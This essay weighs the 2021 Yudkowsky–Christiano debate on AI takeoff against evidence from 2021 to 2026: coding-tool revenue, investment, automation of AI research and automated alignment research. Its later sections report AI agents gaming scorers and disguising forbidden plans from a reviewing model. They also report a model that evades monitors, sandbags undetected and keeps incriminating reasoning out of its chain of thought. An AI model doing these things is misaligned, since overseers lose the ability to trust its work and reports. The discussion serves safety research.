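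In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam takes this as evidence against the benchmarks. He argues that real tasks are messier than those METR can score automatically, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's chart implied. He is right that the horizon on real tasks is shorter than METR's chart implies, but at lower success rates it seems to have grown faster. In October OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 23% in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, unless researchers had also become better at choosing which tasks to give them.

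METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Their co-author Beth Barnes had commented on a draft of Ngo's argument in 2021. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on tasks that a computer can check remained exponential, but models did worse where success depends on judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

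Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this pattern. Christiano asked him in 2021 whether he would be surprised if AI were a big deal in ten years without any "crazy AGI", and he said he would be only mildly surprised. In that scenario, he imagined that people would have built neat things in areas where self-play or huge datasets could take them a long way. Mathematics and code fit that description well, because a computer can check millions of attempts.

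This unevenness lengthens the human-level period as a whole. AI passed the student's score on MATH in 2022 but still could not design a useful evaluation in late 2026. Its passage through the human range has therefore already lasted more than four years across research skills taken together, though it took less time on each skill measured here. People have had years with systems that are better than them at some research skills and worse at others, but much of that time is of limited use if the missing skills are the ones alignment needs most.

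### Did progress need a new idea?

On 21 September 2021 Yudkowsky said it would be early evidence for his side if GPT-like systems stopped improving and needed "any architectural innovation rather than Stack More Layers" to get much further. This would suggest that humans differ from chimpanzees in kind and not only in brain size. Christiano thought "any" was a silly bar, since GPT-3 already differed slightly from GPT-2 in how it normalised the signals between layers. Yudkowsky counted the transformer as an architectural innovation, but not this small change. He refused to say more about which ideas would count, because he did not want to help anybody find them.

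Reasoning models are the obvious candidate. OpenAI previewed the first, o1, in September 2024. To make one, developers take an ordinary language model and use reinforcement learning to reward it for right answers, mostly in mathematics and code. The model learns to write out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI published data that help to separate this from scaling. They show log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from huge amounts of text. For N pieces of text, each predicted with probability p_i, it is:

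log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ ln p_i

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. However, OpenAI had little unseen text to test on and changed how it divides text into pieces. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is partly an artefact.

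This gives Yudkowsky some support, because most of the gains did not come from stacking more layers. But neither of the two parts of his condition clearly holds. Reasoning models are still transformers, so the new idea was in the training, not the architecture. Pretraining had not stopped producing gains either. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4, and the same data show large gains again from GPT-5.3 onwards.

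The spread of reasoning models also seems to fit Christiano's view better. Researchers had known since about 2021 that language models do better when they write out their steps. The first reasoning models were much weaker than those of a year later, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one within about four months. Epoch's change of slope comes five months before o1. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicts that the faster growth in horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. On that account, developers had been spending very little on a useful method and then quickly spent more, which is also how Christiano explained AlphaGo.

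Christiano said in 2021 that a fourfold jump from one clever idea would surprise him. Reasoning training may well have produced a larger jump than that in mathematics, but, as Yudkowsky predicted, no one has published the comparison of computing power that would settle the question. On this evidence, reasoning training brought large gains in some fields but did not contain the kind of core that Yudkowsky expected, because it helped much less where answers can't be checked automatically.

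### What the participants made of it

Cotra, who had moved to METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the software engineering forecasts she had made a month earlier felt "much too conservative". When she made them, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and the original trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 14.5 hours. She had misjudged the pace of a continuous trend, a common mistake among defenders of gradual progress.

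Yudkowsky had to revise his view of scaling, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2023 that GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected this kind of technology to become. In their 2025 book, he and Soares said that the path and timing of AI progress are hard to predict but that the outcome of superintelligence is easy to predict. When OpenAI published its perplexity figures, he commented that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". His point is fair, and it limits what anyone can conclude from smooth curves. Someone who knew in 2021 how perplexity or the capabilities index would develop would still not have known that AI would win Olympiad gold before it could design a good test.

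He had also said in 2021 that the technology that ends the world might begin without any jump on existing tasks, then improve much faster on tasks that few people were watching. If so, the smooth growth in time horizons up to December 2026 is weak evidence against a sudden end, though it is better evidence about the years before one. He had thought a period of "strange half-genius systems" was possible. Counting from o1, which could match an Olympiad medallist on competition problems but still made elementary mistakes elsewhere, that period had already lasted more than two years.

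## Coding tools, investment and the automation of AI research, 2021 to 2026

Christiano expected people to pay more every year for AI systems that were brilliant at some things and poor at others. He thought companies would invest the money in better systems and gradually use them to automate their own AI research, well before AI could do anything catastrophic. Yudkowsky didn't rule this out, but he expected regulation and inertia to prevent much of it. By 2026 there was enough data on sales, investment and research to compare with their predictions.

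### Codex and its successors

The first product Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about was Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to write code and opened to outside developers a month before the debate. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level, and expected further jumps and some imitators. Christiano agreed that it was a radically better demonstration than anything before it, but said it still wasn't useful. He expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming a great deal before the end.

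On 14 September 2021 he put rough numbers on this. Codex might quickly reach some starting point below $10 million a year and then double every year. After n years, its revenue R would be:

R(n) < $10 million × 2^n

That allows at most $320 million after five years. The table compares this ceiling, counted from December 2021, with the revenue of three later coding tools. Microsoft's GitHub sells Copilot, which originally ran on Codex. Cursor is a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude Code is an agent that edits and runs code by itself.

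| Date | Christiano's ceiling | Revenue, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | about $40 million | Copilot, at least $130 million |
| November 2025 | about $150 million | Cursor and Claude Code together, about $2 billion |
| February 2026 | about $180 million | Claude Code alone, over $2.5 billion |

The Copilot figure is an estimate. Microsoft reported 1.3 million paying subscribers that month, and the cheapest subscription cost $100 a year. The other figures come from announcements by Anthropic and Cursor's maker, Anysphere. They are annualised, which means they show the revenue a company would take in over a full year at its current rate.

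Christiano's ceiling was too low by a factor of about 13 in November 2025, even without counting Copilot and OpenAI's own tools. Most of the error is in the growth rate. If revenue started at $10 million in late 2021, it doubled about every seven months until January 2024 and every five or six months after that. Doubling every six months for five years turns $10 million into about $10 billion.

Yudkowsky had given no figure. He said he would have no right to feel very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. But he said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would pick a relatively unregulated product "like Codex or anime waifus", and Codex's industry was a good choice. He also proposed that Christiano would win the argument if income from Codex followed a smooth exponential, and that he himself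 would win if it looked "jumpier", though neither of them knew how to measure that.

Claude Code's revenue went from nothing to $1 billion a year within about nine months of its first preview, which is a jump by most standards. But the overall market for AI coding tools seems to have grown at a fairly steady rate, judging by three rough data points, because Copilot and Cursor were already selling to the same programmers. Christiano's claim was about the market, since he expected weaker products to come first and earn somewhat less.

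He had also said he wouldn't be very surprised if people had been spending $1 billion a year on a technology and its profits jumped from nothing to $1 billion a year. It would be crazy, he thought, if somebody spent $1 billion and then earned $100 billion a year. Anthropic had raised many billions of dollars before it released Claude Code, so the tool's revenue was modest next to the cost of developing the models behind it. His numbers for Codex were badly wrong, but the revenue from coding tools was consistent with the rule he had derived them from.

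AI coding tools are now widely used. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by mid-2026 Claude Code was making 2.6 million commits (saved sets of changes) a week on GitHub, or 4.5% of all public commits. This is evidence of adoption, but it doesn't measure how much work the tool does, because a commit can be anything from a corrected typo to a new program.

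### Investment grew, and world output stayed on trend

In 2021 Christiano guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He expected this spending to reach trillions before AI could take over its own development. Yudkowsky said that spending on this scale sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. A week later he said that spending of more than $50 billion on particular AGI projects would be weak evidence for Christiano's view. He thought spending of $10 trillion might be about 20 times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own.

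Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, up 77% from $410 billion the year before. That total includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI, and is spread across many projects. But in January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion over four years on their Stargate data centres, which would be ten times Yudkowsky's threshold if they spend it all.

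Investment is the clearest evidence for Christiano in this part of the record. He had said that low overall growth of AI would be significant evidence against him, and that he would be worried if an AI could replace programmers while total investment in such systems was still small. Yudkowsky's model allowed AI to stay small until the end. Investment also grew over several years and across several companies, without the tenfold jump in a single year that Christiano said would move him towards Yudkowsky's view. Christiano's rough estimate for the whole cost of building transformative AI, including hardware, research and data centres, was $10 trillion. That would cover almost 14 years of the four companies' capital spending at the 2026 rate, so a single training run that costs as much remains far off.

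World output has hardly responded. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.3% for that year and 3.2% for 2027. Christiano's criterion requires output to double in four years, which takes growth of about 19% a year. At 3.3% a year, output would grow by about 14% in that time.

Yudkowsky had predicted this, because he expected regulation to block most of what AI could add. He suspected that even ten times as many programmers would not raise world output much, though he thought he could easily be wrong.

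AI is still a small part of the economy, which explains the lack of a boom in 2026 more simply than regulation does. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. The four companies' capital spending is about 0.6% of that, and the increase over the previous year is about 0.3% of it.

Both men could still be right on this point. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before a catastrophe, but he didn't say this would happen by 2026. Yudkowsky said that such growth, if it clearly came from AI and not from recovery after a pandemic, would look like the beginning of Christiano's prophecy. He said he would be more interested if producing computing capacity was 2.5% of world output and then quadrupled, raising output by about 10%, which would start to feel like part of a foom. The four companies are at about a quarter of that 2.5%.

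### Four measures of AI's part in AI research

Christiano's marker for AI research was an AI that makes people and AI together twice as good at further AI progress. The doubling applies to the output of the whole field, after accounting for bottlenecks, not to a single task or company.

AI companies mostly publish other kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and uses evidence from inside the company instead. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

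| What is measured | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by AI | over 80%, May 2026 | Anthropic, about itself |
| AI research led by AI | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic, rated by its own models |
| Speed of the staff's work | 1.55 to 4 times as fast, 2026 | outside estimate and disputed claim, discussed below |
| Pace of improvement in AI capability | 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | METR, from Anthropic's data |

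Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, points out in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that the share of lines that AI writes has no clear relation to the amount of useful work it adds. The top row therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had become five times as fast. In 2025, when AI was probably already writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, they estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made them only 20 to 40% faster.

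That range leaves out some of the answers. Anthropic asked seven researchers, and six gave figures, which ranged from 15% to about 100%, with a median of 25%. None of the seven thought the model could do the whole job of a junior researcher.

In a later discussion on Redwood Research's blog, a reader questioned the guess that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. The guess was based on the idea that AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. The reader pointed out that the 90% figure covered only code committed to the relevant repositories. The doubt is reasonable, since somebody presumably wanted that code. But people also commit code that they would never have bothered to write by hand, and AI saves them no time by writing it.

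Even if all the code is worth having, programming is only part of research. Let s be the share of working time that a task used to take, and k the factor by which AI speeds it up. Amdahl's law, a standard result from computing, gives the overall speed-up as:

overall speed = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If researchers spent 30% of their time writing code and AI made this ten times as fast, they would work about 1.37 times as fast overall. Even if writing code took no time, the figure would be only 1.43. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says it has run into this limit, known as Amdahl's law, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

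By the same formula, if Claude took over 26% of the work and people spent no time on it, they would finish the rest 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if people had to supervise Claude, and smaller still if Claude led projects that nobody would otherwise have started. AI also helps with the work that people lead, so the total effect could be larger.

### Did research become twice as fast?

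Estimates of how much faster Anthropic's staff work differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the claim in its title and gives a best guess of about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. Redwood has low confidence in this estimate, and thinks that well-informed employees who had considered the question in detail would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

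Redwood had earlier worked out how much AI would have to speed up research engineers for Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 to come true. Powerful AI means systems that are smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields and can work by themselves for days or weeks. On that schedule, the speedup would be 1.8 times in March 2026, almost 3 times in June and 5 times in September. The estimate of 1.75 is close to the March figure but well below those for June and September. Redwood gave the forecast a probability of about 6%.

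Faster staff don't produce equally fast progress, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run. For illustration, let the pace of research P depend on labour L and computing power K as follows:

P = L^a × K^(1 − a)

If a is one half and computing power stays the same, research goes twice as fast when staff work four times as fast, and about 25% faster when they work 1.55 times as fast. Whether Anthropic has reached Christiano's marker could therefore depend on which of the two figures is right, and on the value of a, which nobody has measured well.

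METR's figure of 1.9 avoids some of these problems because it measures results rather than labour, and its margin of error includes 2. But METR attributes most, not all, of the increase to AI's help. If AI caused between half and all of it, progress was about 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast as it would have been with the help available in October 2025. AI's total effect would be larger, because that earlier help had already sped up progress somewhat. However, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, did not report a sustained doubling of the company's pace.

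By late 2026, one leading company seemed to have come near Christiano's marker without clearly reaching it, but nobody had shown that the whole field had come that close. Outsiders can't say much more, because they depend on what companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the available evidence as patchy and voluntarily disclosed. It warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

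In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose several measures that companies could report. One is the share of AI research spending that goes to capital instead of people. This share should rise if AI is replacing researchers, because companies would spend relatively more on computing and less on salaries, but it would also rise if they ran larger experiments. Chan and colleagues also want to know whether automation speeds up capability more than safety, and whether people can still oversee the research as it accelerates. One can't tell either from benchmarks or the pace of progress, and both matter more than the speed-up itself for anyone who hopes to use the human-level period.

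### Whether the loop can sustain itself

An AI that doubles the speed of research might do so once and then leave progress on its old course. The growing acceleration that Christiano described at the crossover requires each improvement to make the next one come faster. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when this happens. They call it a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress speeds up even if the number of researchers and the amount of training compute stay fixed.

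Their basic model has two loops. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, measured by how little computing power they need to train a model to a given level. In the first loop, existing algorithms affect how easily people find new ones. In the second, better algorithms make AI more capable, and the more capable AI helps to find new algorithms. The strength of the two together is:

E = e₁ + e₂ × e₃

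Here e₁ is the percentage change in the rate of new improvements when A rises by 1%, without extra help from AI. It is usually well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. The number e₃ is the percentage gain in AI capability from the same 1% rise in A, and e₂ is the percentage by which research speeds up for each 1% gain in capability. Progress accelerates by itself if E is greater than 1, and continues but slows down if E is less than 1.

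Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the acceleration can sustain itself only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From the speed-ups that engineers report, they estimate a gain of roughly 9% per point since coding agents appeared. AI research is therefore probably below the threshold, though they think the gain per point has been rising and don't rule out that it will reach 15% soon.

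The 9% figure may be too high. The index rises by about 15 points a year, and 9% per point compounds to a factor of 3.6 over 15 points. That is much closer to the disputed fourfold figure for Anthropic's staff than to Redwood's 1.55. If AI had made research only 1.55 times as productive over those 15 points, the return would be about 3% per point, a fifth of what a self-sustaining acceleration requires.

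This bears directly on Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. He was right that there is a threshold at 1, and these economists arrive at one too. But crossing it need not look like an explosion. If E stays constant, the growth rate g of algorithmic efficiency changes with A like this:

g ∝ A^(E − 1)

Growth slows by about 7% each time A doubles if E is 0.9, and speeds up by about 7% if E is 1.1, so someone watching the curve would have trouble telling whether E was above or below the threshold. Christiano's most extreme schedule, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, corresponds to an E of 2.

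Yudkowsky could answer that E need not stay constant. If a system found his core of generality, e₂ might rise suddenly, and the model allows this. Cunningham and colleagues mostly discuss why the loop could weaken instead. AI might lack the judgement to choose good experiments, so progress would still depend on people. Companies might also run short of data or of computing power for experiments.

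*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the speed of progress is a poor guide to the threshold. It models the growth of capability x as:

dx/dt = r × f(x) × e^Φ

The baseline pace of research is r, and f(x) shows how hard further progress becomes. Φ is the help AI gives. It depends on how capable AI was some time earlier, because developers have to train and deploy a model before it can help. If a company doubles r by hiring and buying chips, progress becomes twice as fast, but this doesn't affect whether AI's help is growing faster than the difficulty. Rapid growth is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-sustaining loop. Because of the delay, a company could also cross the threshold some time before anyone noticed.

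METR's 1.9 could then be an early sign of such a loop, or a temporary gain from coding agents and larger budgets. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to see whether the pace keeps rising when budgets stop growing.

On 21 September 2021, in one of his lesser-known forecasts, Christiano predicted that the computing power needed for a fixed task would tend to fall by less than half each year. Cunningham and colleagues also report that the computing power needed for a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. Halving each year would have given a factor of 128. Two of those years came before the forecast, and GPT-2 is very small by present standards, but this looks like the same mistake Christiano made with Codex, where he expected steady growth but set the rate too low.

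### Results that would favour one view

Christiano expected AI to automate AI research gradually, before the end of the world. When he spoke of AI doing all AI research, Yudkowsky replied that this sounded like "something that happens after the end of the world, hence doesn't happen". Yudkowsky would not have been surprised if a powerful prototype appeared before anyone had used AI to automate much research, either because earlier versions weren't useful for that or because large companies hadn't adopted them. By 2026 large companies had adopted the earlier versions very quickly and were using them above all to automate AI research. That fits Christiano's view better, although an unexpected prototype could still appear.

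One of Christiano's own warning signs counts against him, at least weakly. When Cotra and Yudkowsky asked him what would indicate that he was living in the world Yudkowsky predicted, one of his answers was "giant google-automating-google projects without big external economic impacts". Anthropic says AI leads about a quarter of its research, and the world economy is still growing at its usual rate. Cunningham and colleagues explain how this could go further, with AI becoming very good at the narrow skill of improving AI without becoming much better at the broader work that most of the economy needs.

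Whether the sign has appeared depends on what counts as "giant" and "big". AI leading a quarter of one company's research under human supervision is still some way from a company automating itself. Coding tools that earn billions of dollars also have an external economic impact, even if it is too small to noticeably change world output. The sign would be much harder to dismiss if Claude led 80% of Anthropic's research and world economic growth were still 3.3%.

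Christiano also expected that by the time AI took over its own improvement, hardware and software production and the research behind it would probably make up 10 to 20% of the economy. The four companies' capital spending is only part of that total, but it is 0.6% of world output and would need about five more years of 77% growth to reach 10% by itself. If AI takes over AI research in 2027 or 2028, it will probably do so while the industry is much smaller than he expected and leave the rest of the economy far less time to adapt.

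## Whether AI systems have helped with alignment, 2025 and 2026

Ngo had hoped that AIs would eventually do most of the work on alignment, and by 2026 they were doing some of it. In 2025 researchers released Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI acts out difficult situations to see whether another model misbehaves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that, with little human help, retrains models to remove faults such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

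In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model when its only supervisor is a weaker one, which OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied in 2023. The agents proposed ideas, ran the experiments and did better than human researchers. Jan Leike, a co-author, had helped lead the OpenAI team. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked whether AI could now help alignment researchers as much as it was helping to develop new models.

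### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

The strongest evidence that AI systems can help with alignment comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had teams of AI agents fix ten alignment failures in small language models. Public benchmarks already existed for all ten failures.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
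|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Drops a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that somebody has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when somebody presses it |
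| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Writes differently because of a person's demographic group |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent chose a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the retrained model, and the agents could read each other's results before trying again. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use benchmark data, and another copy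 of Opus 4.8 checked their code for violations.

The score covered three to five benchmarks. If the untrained model scores s₀ on a benchmark, where 1 is perfect, and the retrained model scores s, the method has closed this share of the gap:

c = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares:

overall score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of three gaps scores 32%, although the ordinary average is 55%. A method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero. Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark from the agents, and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

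On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further tests still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced bad behaviour in almost all of Petri's audits. The size of the improvement varied widely. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, but the paper's figures for the full system on sycophancy are 23% and 29%.

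Most of the methods were variations on published ones. On sycophancy, 98% of the attempts trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. So the agents mostly searched well among known ideas, which is still useful because human researchers spend much of their time trying those out.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 proposals from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the failures. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, had each published on at least one of the failures, and had up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An average search cost roughly $130 in model fees, for five agents at about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips. The researchers earned $150 an hour.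 On deception, the researchers closed 20% of the gap, by Anthropic's figures.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing how they performed, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal that passed the capability check scored above zero. Because scores are geometric means, a proposal that fails to improve even one benchmark gets zero, and its author had no chance to notice and fix this.

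Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates the agents' performance. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points above that method's true level. This effect is far too small to explain the difference between 85% and 20%, but the chance to try again might explain much of it. Chen and colleagues suggest that people build the benchmarks, let agents find promising methods, and then refine those methods.

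They also started 30 new runs from a human proposal, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. For problems of this kind, the agents apparently didn't need an experienced researcher to choose a direction for them.

Another experiment came close to the plan Christiano and OpenAI had favoured, in which each AI helps align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 made training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The two models were two points apart on Epoch's capabilities index, or about seven weeks of progress at 15 points a year. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and raised the early version's alignment score to 65%. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples, while published recipes for other models use hundreds of thousands.

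This is impressive, but Sonnet 5 chose its data by running the same kind of Petri audit that produced the score, so the result is weak evidence about failures that the audit doesn't cover, or about what would happen after a lot of further training on other tasks. The paper first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title, which replaces "reliably" with "well-characterized", describes the result better.

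### Two research questions without a score

The same model did much worse when the task had no numerical score to improve. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees and a further budget for chips. The researchers who had written the papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

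One of the questions was close to alignment. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other question was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering, including literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to broken computing environments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents failed at choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

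Both agents gave up on their best ideas too early. The one working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Neither spent half of its budget for model fees. They asked AI reviewers for criticism, and their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but they listed fatal faults beside minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

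That might mean AI is better at judging research than at doing it, in which case developers could use its judgements for training. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell, because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had their own answers to the same questions, knew that an AI had written the work. When one of the experiments was repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in nearly all the same ways. But AI has improved since, so these failures may not last long. Chen and colleagues put their early version of Opus 4.8 at 158 on Epoch's index, and by November the record was 174, a gain that takes about a year at the usual rate.

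Both studies fit Ngo's 2021 picture of an AI that experiments well for a few days but loses track of longer work. Chen and colleagues' agents started each attempt in a fresh session, with notes from earlier attempts, and did good work. Kirgis and colleagues' agents drifted from their instructions within six days. Ngo thought such a limit would make an AI safer, and it may, but here it also made the AI much less useful for open-ended research.

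### Work that people have to judge

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) divides research tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, have clear standards of success. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper implies, lack such standards, and experts may reasonably disagree about them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which people's judgement is systematically wrong.

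They think alignment has more of these than capability research does. A developer who wants a more capable model can train it, test it and try again. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do something catastrophic to see whether it will, so they have to test stand-ins and judge what the results mean. Somebody must also eventually combine the evidence into an estimate of whether the next model is safe.

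Such an estimate can be badly wrong even if every piece of evidence is sound. Suppose a misaligned model has a 30% chance of passing each of ten safety tests. If the tests are independent, it passes all ten about six times in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets the model through, it passes all ten at least 5% of the time, which is more than 8,000 times as often. Tests designed by copies of one AI are especially likely to share a flaw, because the copies have the same weights and training.

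Bowkis and colleagues argue that training rewards an AI for work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain are the ones those judges tend to miss. Their argument doesn't require any AI to be plotting against people. They give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake, and reviewers might not think to look for it.

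This is much the same as Yudkowsky's 2022 objection that people can't recognise good alignment work, but it is more specific about where they will go wrong. It also allows for a solution. Developers could train AIs on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, or break hard judgements into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues consider both open research problems.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes between running experiments, improving people's understanding of what to aim for, and making particular models more aligned. He thinks AI agents are already best suited to the first. But he groups benchmark design with conceptual work, because it requires the same kind of judgement and is often the hardest part of an experiment. In Chen and colleagues' study, people had designed the benchmarks in advance. METR tried that autumn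 to get useful evaluations from models and failed, which suggests that this design work still depended on people.

Slow tests could also become a problem. Sonnet 5 could test 50 solutions in 60 hours because each test was short. If a failure only shows up after an agent has worked for three days, testing 50 solutions one after another takes 150 days. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where developers get results sooner. If so, a human-level period of a given length would advance alignment less than capability.

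### Whether people can see what the AI is doing

Chen and colleagues checked all 1,601 of their agents' attempts for cheating and found it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, the agent built training data that copied the format of a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewing model would approve it. They detected no cheating in the winning methods.

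The monitor could read the agents' chains of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before it answers, and some agents openly described there what they were doing. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A 2.4% rate is therefore much less reassuring about a model that hides its reasoning than about these agents.

OpenAI reported movement in that direction a few days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, describes Astra as harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that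 it was hiding messages in ordinary text.

By OpenAI's other measures, Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged it about half as often for serious misbehaviour. The two findings are compatible, since a model can behave better and also be better at hiding. But the number of flags is the product of how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitors notice:

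flags = misbehaviour × share detected

If the share of misbehaviour detected had fallen from 90% to 60%, half as many flags would mean only 25% less misbehaviour. Those percentages are invented, and OpenAI's evasion results come from tests in which it told the model to evade detection. Still, anyone who relies on a drop in flags as evidence of less misbehaviour needs to know that detection hasn't become worse.

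An AI's ability to underperform unnoticed matters most in alignment research. Christiano's argument that training weeds out AIs that hold back is stronger where there is a benchmark for good work. If researchers don't know how good an AI's ideas about alignment could be, they won't notice when it offers worse ones.

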